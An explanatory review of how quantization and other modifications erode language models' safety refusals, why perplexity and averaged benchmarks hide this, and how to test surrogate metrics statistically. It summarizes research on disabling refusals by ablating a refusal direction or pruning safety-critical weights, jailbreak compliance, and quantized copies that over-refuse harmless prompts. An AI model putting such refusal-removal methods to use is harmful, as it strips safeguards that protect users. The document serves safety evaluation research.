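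Servers can also save memory by quantizing the *key-value cache*, which holds a model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested this on 11 models with up to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Refusals began to collapse at different numbers of bits in different model families, and no setting was safe for all of them.

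### Why the audits disagree

*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method in its tests weakened safety. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied quantization together with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. They found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on most models' safety and that temperature mattered more, according to a summary in Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*.

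The results disagree partly because "a 4-bit model" can mean many different sets of weights. The refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B fell by about 62 points in Kadadekar's AWQ copy. When Abbas and colleagues tested the same model in NF4, a 4-bit format built into a widely used software library, its refusal rate changed by 0.4 points. Two AWQ copies of the same model can also differ. Kadadekar's copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused far less than the original, while the refusal rate of Kaya's copy barely changed. Kadadekar and Kaya used different programs to make the copies and different prompts to test them. If the direction of a shift in refusal depends on the exact rounding error, as Kaya's experiment suggests, two careful audits of the same model can reach opposite results.

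The measured loss of safety also depends on how hard the prompts are. Kharinaev and colleagues selected the harder questions from an existing test, 1,067 in all. AWQ reduced Llama's share of safe replies by only 0.6 points on the full test but by 3.6 points on the harder questions, a drop that a study using only easy prompts would have missed.

Abbas and colleagues examined errors in detecting refusals, using eight models with fewer than two billion weights. Their first detector searched the start of each reply for 30 common phrases. In a sample of 90 hand-labeled replies, it found only a third of the refusals. One model family used curly apostrophes, which the detector didn't recognize, and some refusals came after a long preamble. The researchers deliberately included many such cases in the sample, so the detector's usual error rate would be lower.

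Such errors are most misleading if quantization also changes how a model words its refusals, because the detector can then record a loss that didn't happen. Kadadekar's results may be affected, because the copies that lost the most refusals also varied their wording the most. However, the judge models still found very large losses in the worst copies, so changes in wording can't explain those losses.

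After correcting the detector, Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered the average refusal rate by 4.7 points. Using the human labels, they estimated that about 2.6 of those points were refusals that had become harmful answers, 1.0 were refusals that had become harmless replies, and 1.1 were replies that were still refusals but that the detector had missed. The estimate assumes that the automatic labels are equally reliable before and after quantization. With only 51 relevant human-labeled replies, the researchers couldn't rule out a difference in reliability large enough to erase the rise in harmful answers or double it.

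Incoherent replies can also inflate measured compliance. In *Jagged Robustness*, the simpler 4-bit method seemed to raise a 1.7-billion-weight model's compliance with harmful requests from 57% to 78%. But the share of repetitive, incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%, so much of the apparent compliance may have been useless text. The model's score on a coding test also fell from 41% to 9%, so an ordinary capability check would have revealed the failure.

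### Copies that kept their refusals

Many quantized copies showed little or no change in refusals. None of Kadadekar's 22 GGUF copies at about 4 bits or more changed by more than 2.7 points by the judge's labels. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. Four of the eight models in the study by Abbas and colleagues changed by no more than 1.2 points at 4 bits. Linguists in Kharinaev's study labeled 90.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies safe, and 90.8% of its QUIK copy's.

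Research on social bias supports the same conclusion. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, who ran the 50-model study of flipped answers, found in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) that only 11.4% of the changes in average bias scores were statistically significant after correction. The significant changes were as likely to be improvements as losses.

These results are evidence against quantization generally destroying safety training, but most of them don't meet the standard for equivalence. Kaya's 4-bit GGUF copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.5 percentage points more often than the original (interval −0.8 to +6.0). The change is not significant, but the interval extends above three points, so a team with a three-point equivalence margin could not approve the copy on this evidence. The judge's label also changed on 11.5% of the prompts.

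A model's refusal rate for harmful requests can also stay steady while its over-refusal changes. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate for harmful requests changed by only one point at 4 bits, but its refusal rate for safe prompts rose by 22.4 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B also kept its refusals of harmful requests, but its refusal rate for safe prompts fell by 15.2 points.

Most of these audits used models with eight billion weights or fewer, so they give little direct evidence about larger ones. One case with a much larger model suggests that size alone does not prevent such changes. The company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China. According to *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a quantized copy went back to refusing to discuss them.

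## Why an average score can hold while refusals change

A capability score can stay almost constant while refusals collapse, because very little of what the score averages has anything to do with refusing. Suppose a test text has 300,000 tokens, 500 of which open replies to harmful requests. After quantization, each of those 500 tokens loses 2 nats of log-probability, so its probability falls by a factor of 7.4, for example from 95% to 13%. The other tokens don't change. The average loss per token then rises by 500 × 2 / 300,000, or 0.0033 nats, and perplexity barely moves:

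$$6.00 \times e^{0.0033} = 6.02$$

The team with the 4-bit copy accepted a rise in perplexity from 6.0 to 6.1. If the whole rise came from these 500 tokens, the log-probability of each would have fallen by about 10 nats, making it about 20,000 times less likely. In practice, perplexity is even less informative about refusals, because the usual test texts, such as Wikipedia articles, contain almost no replies to harmful requests.

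Averaging across benchmarks dilutes a loss in the same way. If nine benchmarks rise by 2 points and a tenth, which tests safety, falls by 20, the average falls by only 0.2 points. If the developer leaves out the safety benchmark, the average rises by 2 points.

Dilution in the average can hide a change in refusals, but it doesn't explain why refusals would change more than anything else. If rounding raised the loss on every token by 2 nats, perplexity would rise from 6 to 44, which would be obvious. Dilution can therefore hide the change only if the damage falls mainly on refusals, or if a small error is enough to reverse them.

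### The opening tokens of a reply

Models often settle whether to refuse in the first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that, on harmful text, chat models and the base models they were built from assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens but much more similar ones to later tokens.

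A further experiment suggests that these openings largely determine the rest of the reply. The Llama-2 base model, which was trained only to predict text and had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

This makes dilution worse. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal that is 325 tokens long. If quantization lowered the log-probability of each of its first three tokens by 2 nats and left the rest unchanged, perplexity on that refusal would rise by less than 2%, although the model would be much less likely to begin it.

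Kaya's experiments support this account only in part. On the jailbreak prompts where 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original, Kaya repeated the comparison with the opening words of every reply fixed in advance. The difference disappeared (−1.3 points, interval −5.8 to +3.5), so it seems to have depended on how the replies began. But on another set of prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies more often than the original even with the opening fixed (24.2% against 18.0%), so some of the damage must affect later tokens.

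Newer training methods may also spread safety more evenly through a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method reduced the probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as much as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless content more clearly as a reply goes on, though the difference appears mainly at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

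### A small part of the model

Refusals may also depend on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified weights in Llama-2 chat models, about 3% of the total, that mattered for refusing but little for ordinary tasks. Without these weights, the models went from refusing every harmful request in the test to complying with more than 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks changed little.

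Wei and colleagues chose weights that mattered little for ordinary tasks, so it isn't surprising that accuracy survived. The more informative result is that such a small set was enough to disable refusals. It shows that a model can lose refusals with little loss of capability. It doesn't show that quantization causes this kind of loss, since rounding changes nearly every weight. Other weights also matter for refusals. When Wei and colleagues kept the original set fixed during fine-tuning, refusals survived only light fine-tuning, perhaps because changes to other weights could still disable them.

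In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' average activations, the numbers a model computes at each point in a text, for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Removing the pattern made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

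*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later examined 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions rather than a single one. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model can't do. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which models represented harmfulness separately from refusal. A model can therefore stop refusing even though its activations still represent the request as harmful.

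### Decision margins

Like the multiple-choice answers that Dutta and colleagues studied, a refusal can flip because the model only narrowly favored it. Let the *margin* *m* be the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of the most likely compliant one, so the model refuses when *m* is positive. If rounding adds a random error with standard deviation σ to the margin, the chance that the refusal flips is

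$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With σ at 0.5, a refusal with a margin of 0.2 flips about 34% of the time, one with a margin of 1 flips about 2% of the time, and one with a margin of 2 almost never flips. The error is equally large in all three cases.

Xu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to margins in a model's activations. A refusal flips less than 5% of the time if its margin exceeds 1.65σ and more than 25% of the time if its margin is below 0.67σ. If a fifth of a model's refusals have margins below 0.67σ, at least 5% of all its refusals should flip.

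*QuantiBias* explains that the rounding step doubles with each bit removed, so going from 8 bits to 4 makes it about 16 times larger. If the size of the error, σ, grows in proportion, it might be 0.03 at 8 bits and 0.5 at 4. A refusal with a margin of 0.2 would then almost never flip at 8 bits but would have about a one-in-three chance of flipping at 4.

In the models that *QuantiBias* tested, refusals of openly harmful requests survived compression, but bias in open-ended writing got worse. The paper attributes this to safety training, which directly rewards such refusals and so gives them wide margins. This would also explain why Kharinaev's harder questions showed a larger loss than the full test. Kaya cites a 2026 comparison by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that failed were those that were weakest in the original model.

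Studies of other decisions support the link between narrow margins and flips. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) sorted questions by how confident the original model was. Questions where its top answer had a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the set but accounted for 86% of the flips in one 4-bit copy. The same copy still gave a different answer from the original on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident.

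Random error may be too simple a model of rounding. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in 2026 that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, according to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that makes decisions in one pass. The proposed relation predicts how often decisions flip in 16 language models:

$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

Here *m*′ is the margin after quantization, and *c* is usually below 1. If *c* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.3, a margin of 5 falls to 3.7 and the model still refuses, but a margin of 0.3 falls to −0.06 and the model no longer refuses. Shrinkage alone can't change a margin's sign, so an offset or random error has to push it past zero.

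*Sirius-Tiamat* found a different pattern in its own model. The margins hardly shrank, but they shifted down by 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with increasing noise. The model also made many more narrow decisions on unfamiliar material, with 59% of its margins below 1 on public test sets, compared with 4% on data like its training data. The same compressed copy can therefore look stable on one set of prompts and unstable on another.

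Narrow margins explain which replies are likely to change, but not the overall direction. A consistent offset would help explain why the real rounding error moved Llama-3.2-3B mostly toward refusal, while Kaya's random errors roughly canceled out on average.

Kaya's data also suggest why perplexity changes so little in response to small errors. Halving the rounding error cut the loss of log-likelihood nearly eightfold, but it cut the fall in compliance by less than half. Kaya measured likelihood on the original model's own replies, which that model already gives close to the highest probability possible. Near that maximum, a small error barely lowers the likelihood. Compliance doesn't start near such a maximum, so even a small error can shift it.

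### What the internal measurements failed to explain

If damage to a known refusal mechanism caused the failures, measuring that mechanism should identify the copies that stopped refusing. Kadadekar tried this on 17 of the 51 copies, which were the uncompressed models and their AWQ and GPTQ versions.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every compressed copy |
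| Rounding error in safety-associated neurons | 1.39 times the error in other neurons, but not specific to copies that lost refusals |
| Uncertainty about the first token | No detectable difference between dangerous and neutral copies |
| Calibration, or how confidence changed | No detectable difference |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, so the refusal direction was almost unchanged even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. The safety-associated neurons were the 5% in each examined layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The extra error in these neurons is a plausible cause of damage, but it also appeared in copies that still refused, so a team couldn't use it to identify the unsafe copies.

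A model's refusals can change even when its refusal direction doesn't. Suppose a model refuses when its activations reach at least 2 units along that direction, and a particular request brings them to 2.3. If rounding lowers that to 1.9 without changing the direction, the model complies. Kadadekar's cosine similarity would not detect this change.

Kaya measured how far each copy's activations lay along the original refusal direction. In 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the activations moved away from refusal, as expected for a copy that gave more harmful replies. But they moved even further on prompts where the model's behavior didn't change. In Llama-3.2-3B, the copy with twice the rounding error had the largest increase in refusals, yet its activations moved away from refusal. Kadadekar's study had only 11 compressed copies and Kaya's had about 15 per model, so a moderate relationship could have gone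 undetected. Still, neither measurement is reliable enough to replace a refusal test.

The arrangement of values inside the model may explain more. Because the largest value in a group sets the rounding step for the rest, a single outlier can erase smaller values. In the earlier rounding example, 0.34 would become zero instead of 0.30 if the largest value were 7.0 instead of 0.70. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) attributes the loss of refusals under cache quantization to overlap between such outliers and the channels that carry refusal. Differences in this overlap could explain why similar models respond differently to the same setting. The paper's evidence comes from compressing the key-value cache, so it may not apply to Kadadekar's copies, whose developers had compressed the weights.

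In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose measuring, before a model writes anything, whether its internal state distinguishes dangerous prompts from safe ones that merely sound alarming. They note that a model can keep this ability but stop refusing, so they check their results against its replies.

### Repairs as a test

Compression methods usually minimize *reconstruction error*, the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed models on a sample of ordinary text. Refusals contribute almost nothing to this error, just as they contribute almost nothing to perplexity. If that is why compressed models lose refusals, adding information about safety to the objective should preserve more refusals without reducing capability much. Two repair methods test this prediction.

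Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use the difference between a chat model and its base model as the safety signal. Their loss rewards a compressed copy for matching the chat model and penalizes it for resembling the base model on tokens where the two disagree most:

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}}) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}})$$

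The first term covers the chat model's most likely tokens, and α, set to 0.75, controls the strength of the penalty. The method needs no harmful prompts, only 128 samples of Wikipedia text. Wee and colleagues compared it with three ordinary losses on Llama-3.1-8B, storing both weights and activations in 4 bits:

| What the method minimizes | Reconstruction error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
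|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uncompressed) | – | 7.23 | 68.3% | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2 |
| KL divergence, all tokens | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0 |
| KL divergence, likeliest tokens | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5 |
| Contrastive alignment loss | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1 |

The copy with the lowest reconstruction error had the lowest safety score, and the copy with the highest safety score had the worst perplexity. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. SafetyBench tests knowledge about safety, and Kharinaev's edited Llama kept its average on that test after losing many of its refusals. Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to harmful requests, but only for Qwen2-7B. The gain on SafetyBench also depended on α, with scores of 58.1 at α = 0.5 and 59.0 at α = 1. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the method beat the best ordinary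 alternative by less than one point.

Much of the data from Wee and colleagues is evidence against their conclusion that perplexity and safety are decoupled. Among the six existing compression methods they tested on Llama-3.1-8B, lower perplexity went with a higher SafetyBench score, except with the two methods that had severely damaged the model. Perplexity seems to be a reasonable guide to safety knowledge when methods share similar objectives, but it became misleading when the objective changed.

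*Q-resafe* tests behavior more directly. It sends prompts to both the original model and the quantized copy, then trains the copy to prefer the original's replies to its own. It updates only the weights that appear most important for safety. For a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results depended on how many weights it could update:

| Share of weights updated | Compliance with harmful requests | MT-Bench |
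|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| All | 1.6% | 7.3 |

The uncompressed model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and scored 6.65 on MT-Bench. The damaged copy had therefore lost little general quality but refused many fewer harmful requests, and the repair restored nearly all of the lost refusals. The repair also raised general quality, so its training did more than make the model safer. The damaged copy's figures match those of a copy made with QLoRA, which also fine-tunes the model, so rounding may not have caused all of the damage.

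The repair gives little support to the idea that a tiny group of weights controls refusals, because updating even 20% of the weights left substantial harm. Selecting weights also did not make the repair more effective. On the QLoRA copy, *Q-resafe* and ordinary preference training without weight selection both reduced compliance to 2.4%, though *Q-resafe* took 1.2 hours of computing instead of 3.8.

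A version without further training is a better test of whether rounding particular weights caused the loss. It kept the safety-critical weights of Llama-2 at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. Averaged over six settings for how randomly the model chose its words, compliance was 24.6% for the original, 36.4% after AWQ and 25.0% with the protected weights. MT-Bench scores were almost the same for the two compressed copies, at 6.51 and 6.52. However, *Q-resafe* treats 60% of weights as safety-critical by default. If this experiment used that share, most of the weights stayed at 16 bits, and protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights might also have helped.

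### Parallels with failed drug trials

Perplexity is calculated from the probability of every token, so averaging can dilute a change in refusals until it barely affects the score. A developer could recover much of that change by reporting the opening tokens of refusals separately. The interferon gamma trial is a loose parallel, since its treatment changed patients' infections but barely affected the laboratory measure, which tested a different process.

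Selective damage to the weights behind refusal is closer to CAST, where drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but killed patients through a mechanism that measure didn't capture. However, a drug's side effect usually recurs from one batch to the next, whereas another 4-bit copy of the same model can have a different rounding error and shift refusals in the opposite direction.

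Narrow margins most closely resemble the failure of transitivity, in which the average surrogate improves or holds steady while the patients whose outcomes depend on it most get worse. In the medical case, each patient has both a surrogate value and an outcome. But the usual test doesn't give a harmful prompt its own perplexity score, so a developer can't find the vulnerable prompts by sorting the results.

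Confounding may explain why perplexity tracked safety knowledge in Wee's comparison. Heavy rounding worsens both, so the two move together across ordinary compression methods, even if neither affects the other. HDL may have misled researchers in a similar way, since it was associated with good health until a drug raised it by an unusual route. The parallel is imperfect because a patient's underlying health is hard to observe, whereas a developer chooses how coarsely to round and can vary it in an experiment.

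## How to test whether a capability score predicts a change in safety

Even a team that can fully explain why refusals fail needs a record of many past modifications to learn how often models lose refusals while perplexity stays steady. The record must include the change in both measurements for each modification. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, works out how companies could use such a record to decide on changes to AI products.

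Suppose a company wants to rewrite its AI support agent's instructions. It can run an *eval*, in which a judge model scores the agent's replies to sample tasks. It can also run an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns real customers to the old or new version and compares how many get their problems solved. The eval score is a surrogate for the true outcome, which the A/B test measures. Schultzberg asks when a company can release a change to everyone based on the eval alone.

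### Four levels of validity

An eval can be valid at four levels, and good evidence at one level may be worthless at another.

| Level | What has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A judge's labels and people's labels for the same replies | The judge and human reviewers approve the same replies |
| System | Scores and human preferences across different models | A benchmark ranks ten models as users do |
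| Unit | Surrogate and outcome for the same user | The score of a customer's replies accounts for whether the agent solved the problem |
| Trial | Effects on the eval and effects on the outcome across many changes | Changes that raise the score more also solve more problems |

Companies usually validate a metric on individual outputs and across systems, but the decision to ship a change depends on trial-level validity, which is whether a change in the metric predicts a change in the outcome. Researchers have mostly validated AI safety scores in the same two ways. Comparing a refusal judge with human labels tests the judge on individual outputs, and the correlations that Ren and colleagues found between capability and safety were across systems.

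Unit-level validity is what the Prentice criterion describes. Schultzberg proves that it is independent of trial-level validity by constructing an example of each without the other. In one example, four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on the score | Effect on the outcome per point of score | Total effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
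| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each change, users' outcomes depend on the treatment only through the score, so the Prentice criterion holds exactly. But a company that sees the score rise by 2 points still can't tell whether the change helps or harms users.

In the opposite example, every change has the same average effect on the score as on the outcome, so the eval perfectly predicts the average effect on the outcome. Individual users' scores and outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons. Among users with the same score, those who received the new version have better outcomes on average, so the Prentice criterion is not met.

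Given this result, a team that wants to use perplexity doesn't have to check the Prentice criterion, which it can't do with its usual tests. It only needs the two average changes for each of many modifications.

### Noise in the record

Measurement error can make a good surrogate look poor. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects of past changes on the eval have a variance of 4, and the error in measuring them has a variance of 1. So only 4/5 of the observed variation, or 0.8, is real. The effects on the outcome are smaller, with a variance of 0.09, and A/B tests measure them with an equally large error variance, so the real share is 0.5. If the true *R*² between the two effects is 0.6, the company will observe

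$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

Schultzberg corrects for measurement error by subtracting the known error variances from the observed variances, much as Daniels and Hughes did for drug trials. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true *R*² of 0.5, and equal amounts of noise and real variation, the estimated *R*² averaged 0.13 without the correction and 0.53 with it. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

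The correction can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If the errors in the eval and the A/B test are correlated at 0.5, perhaps because both use the same customer sessions, the average estimate rises from about 0.6 to 0.98. Selective records can also inflate the estimate. In one example, a company had recorded only changes with above-average eval results, and the estimate was 1 when the true value was 0.6.

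### Ship, test or kill

Once the company knows how the effects are related, it can calculate the chance that a new change with a given eval result fails to improve the outcome. It chooses a tolerable risk α, ships the change if that chance is at most α, and drops it if the chance of improvement is at most α. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

If the true *R*² is 0.6 and α is 10%, the company ships any change that raises the eval score by at least 2.94 points. A gain of that size predicts an improvement of 0.28 points in the share of problems solved. The true effect varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance that it is zero or negative. The company rejects any change that lowers the score by at least 3.02 points. It ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and must A/B test the other 80%.

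The shipping threshold is Schultzberg's version of the surrogate threshold effect from medicine. It rises to 4.84 points if *R*² is 0.3 and falls to 1.85 if *R*² is 0.9. These figures apply when the company knows the relationship exactly and the effects follow a normal distribution. When Schultzberg simulated companies that estimated the relationship from 200 past changes and aimed for a 5% risk, 13% of them got a rule whose actual risk was above 5%.

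### A judge that treats the two versions differently

A biased judge is more dangerous than a noisy one. Suppose a new version of a model raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly approves 5% of bad replies from both versions, but it approves 90% of the old version's good replies and only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it marks down their style. The judge's overall approval rate then falls from about 58.6% to 58.3%, even though the share of good replies rose.

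| | Good replies | Good replies approved | Bad replies approved | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 90% | 5% | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 87% | 5% | 58.30% |

The company measures a loss of 0.25 points, although the real change is a gain of 2.0 points. Adding more tasks will only make the company more confident in this wrong result.

The same thing can happen with refusals. Suppose a model and its 4-bit copy both refuse 90% of harmful requests, but the copy words its refusals less predictably. If the judge recognizes 98% of the original's refusals and 93% of the copy's, the measured refusal rate falls by 4.5 points even though the actual rate is unchanged. Abbas and colleagues, who derive the same formula for quantized models, suggest having people label both versions' replies wherever the automatic label changed.

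Their results show that the choice of scoring method can also reverse the direction of a change in a capability score. They tested a 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B on questions that ask a model to choose between a correct and a made-up answer. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer, but fell by 13.6 points when they listed the answers and had the model choose a letter. Many reports leave out the scoring method, even though it could determine whether a team finds that its surrogate improved or worsened.

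### Pooling, and what happens after the rule is in use

Schultzberg shows that a company that combines different kinds of change to build a larger record can create a relationship that doesn't exist. Suppose one kind of change lowers both the eval score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. If the two effects vary independently within each kind, each with a variance of 1, *R*² is zero within each kind but 0.81 in the combined record.

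In a more realistic simulation, the eval predicted outcomes well for one kind of change (*R*² of 0.72) and hardly at all for another (0.02). For both kinds combined, *R*² was 0.27. When Schultzberg applied a rule based on the combined data to the second kind, 10.6% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, against a target of 5%. A rule based on the second kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points, so every change would have gone to an A/B test.

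It is easy to make the same mistake with compressed models, because heavy rounding tends to worsen both perplexity and refusals. A strong relationship between the two across 8-bit and 2-bit copies would be little help in predicting which 4-bit copies are safe.

A rule that works at first can also stop working without anyone noticing. Once the company ships changes on the eval alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect customers. Schultzberg simulated a company whose developers begin to find changes that raise the eval score without helping customers. The share of shipped changes that failed to improve the outcome rose to 31%, though the rule was supposed to keep it to 10% at most. The company still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but monitoring those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

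Schultzberg proposes randomly selecting some of the changes that the rule would ship and A/B testing them anyway. When the simulated company tested 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. The selection has to be random because a company that tests only suspicious changes won't learn how often the others fail.

### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for its articles on randomly chosen readers. After exclusions, the data contained 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the true outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

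The measurements were fairly precise, with real variation making up 93% of the observed differences in ratings and 74% of those in clicks. Even after correction for noise, *R*² was only 0.023. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so under the rule every headline went to an A/B test.

The weak relationship isn't surprising, since a headline that gives away the story may leave readers less reason to click. The test shows that the rule can detect a useless surrogate and fall back on direct testing, but not how well the rule works with a good surrogate or with changes to an AI system.

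### A version for refusals

Schultzberg doesn't apply the method to safety, and the following adaptation is a hypothetical design, not one that researchers have tested. It has four steps:

1. Before measuring anything, the team defines a class of modifications, such as 4-bit AWQ copies of chat models with 1 to 10 billion weights.
2. For many modifications in that class, it measures the change in the capability score and the change in the refusal rate, along with the error in each.
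3. It sets a margin δ, the largest loss of refusals it will accept.
4. For a new copy whose score has changed by *x*, it skips the refusal test only if the estimated chance of losing more than δ is at most α:

$$P(\text{change in refusal rate} < -\delta \mid \text{change in score} = x) \le \alpha$$

The last step differs from the product rule because the team wants to rule out a loss, not show a gain. Suppose the team accepts at most a 5% chance (α) that refusal falls by more than 3 points (δ), and that true changes in refusal across the class have a standard deviation of 5 points. The new copy's perplexity has barely moved, and the record predicts no change in its refusals. If *R*² is 0.6, the actual change will still vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which leaves a 17% chance of losing more than 3 points. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an *R*²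 of about 0.87.

The team should also check whether the score improves on a prediction from the class's record. If changes in refusal across the class average zero with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the chance of losing more than 3 points is about 2% before considering perplexity. The team could then reasonably skip the refusal test based on that record alone. The 22 GGUF copies at 4 bits or more that Kadadekar tested may be such a class, since none changed by more than 2.7 points by the judge's labels. But even if all 22 were independent, up to 13% of similar copies could exceed the 3-point margin (with 95% confidence). It would take 59 independent copies without a failure to bring that figure below 5%.

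*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of more efficient ways to run fairness and safety tests, sets no universal value for the margin δ because the acceptable change depends on the application. A margin applied to an average score can also hide a serious loss in one category. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned racial or religious groups but consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. A team could therefore set a separate margin for each kind of harm, although it would need more prompts.

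The team also needs to decide in advance whether it wants to predict refusal or harmlessness. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, the models complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, because some answers that weren't refusals were still safe. The two measures agreed less closely in smaller models, possibly because those models' replies were less coherent and harder to judge.

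### What data exist

Kadadekar's study comes closest to having the data this test needs, and the released data include the full table. But the 45 compressed copies come from only six models, and all the copies of a model share one baseline. If the original's measured refusal rate happens to be too high, every copy will seem to have lost refusals. Dividing the copies into classes leaves only five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Kadadekar also didn't run formal equivalence tests.

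Other studies would add little to any one class. Abbas and colleagues released replies and labels for eight models in two compressed formats, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on four tasks. The studies use different prompts, judges and capability scores, so combining them would risk the pooling error.

A much larger record is feasible. Felicio compared the predicted tokens, but not the refusals, of 802 altered copies of 19 models. If researchers sent harmful requests to a similarly large collection of altered chat models, they could estimate the relationship between capability scores and safety separately for several classes.

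The records would need to include copies that failed a perplexity check. Developers tend to publish only copies that pass, so a record built from public downloads would be selective in the same way as Schultzberg's. The refusal tests would also have to be fairly large. With 220 prompts and a tenth of the labels changing, the standard error of a change in the refusal rate is about 2.1 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 4,000 prompts.

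### Two differences from medicine

Researchers can give a language model the same prompt before and after a modification, so they can observe its answers both with and without the change. In medicine, nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so researchers have to infer it. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, try to estimate this outcome with a model trained on untreated people to predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They apply the model to recordings made before and after treatment, and the earlier recording yields a prediction of what would have happened without treatment.

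A team that has both versions' replies can see which refusals changed as well as how many. New refusals can offset lost ones in the refusal rate, as gains and losses do in exam scores, so the team would want to read the copy's reply to every request that only the original refused.

The comparison is imperfect because the same model may not give the same reply twice. Abbas and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B in two different orders. At full precision, 92% of the replies were identical and one refusal label changed. At 8 bits, 4% were identical and 35 labels changed, because the 8-bit method's output depends on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. Of those 35 labels, 15 changed in one direction and 20 in the other. These changes nearly canceled, so the overall refusal rate was more reliable than any single pair of replies.

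Medical researchers have the advantage of being able to measure a surrogate and an outcome in the same patient, whereas perplexity and refusals have no such shared unit. A team could create one by measuring, for each harmful request, how much probability the model assigns to a first sentence that refuses, then checking whether that probability predicts the model's actual reply. But this probability is not a capability score, and the team would still need a set of harmful requests, so it would avoid only the work of generating and judging the replies.

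### Why not just run the refusal test?

One objection to this approach is that refusal tests are already easy to run. A company has good reason to avoid an A/B test, which can take weeks and exposes real customers to a bad change. A refusal test requires only a few hundred short replies and a judge to label them. To validate perplexity as a substitute, researchers might have to run refusal tests on 200 modified models just to find out whether they can skip the test on the next one.

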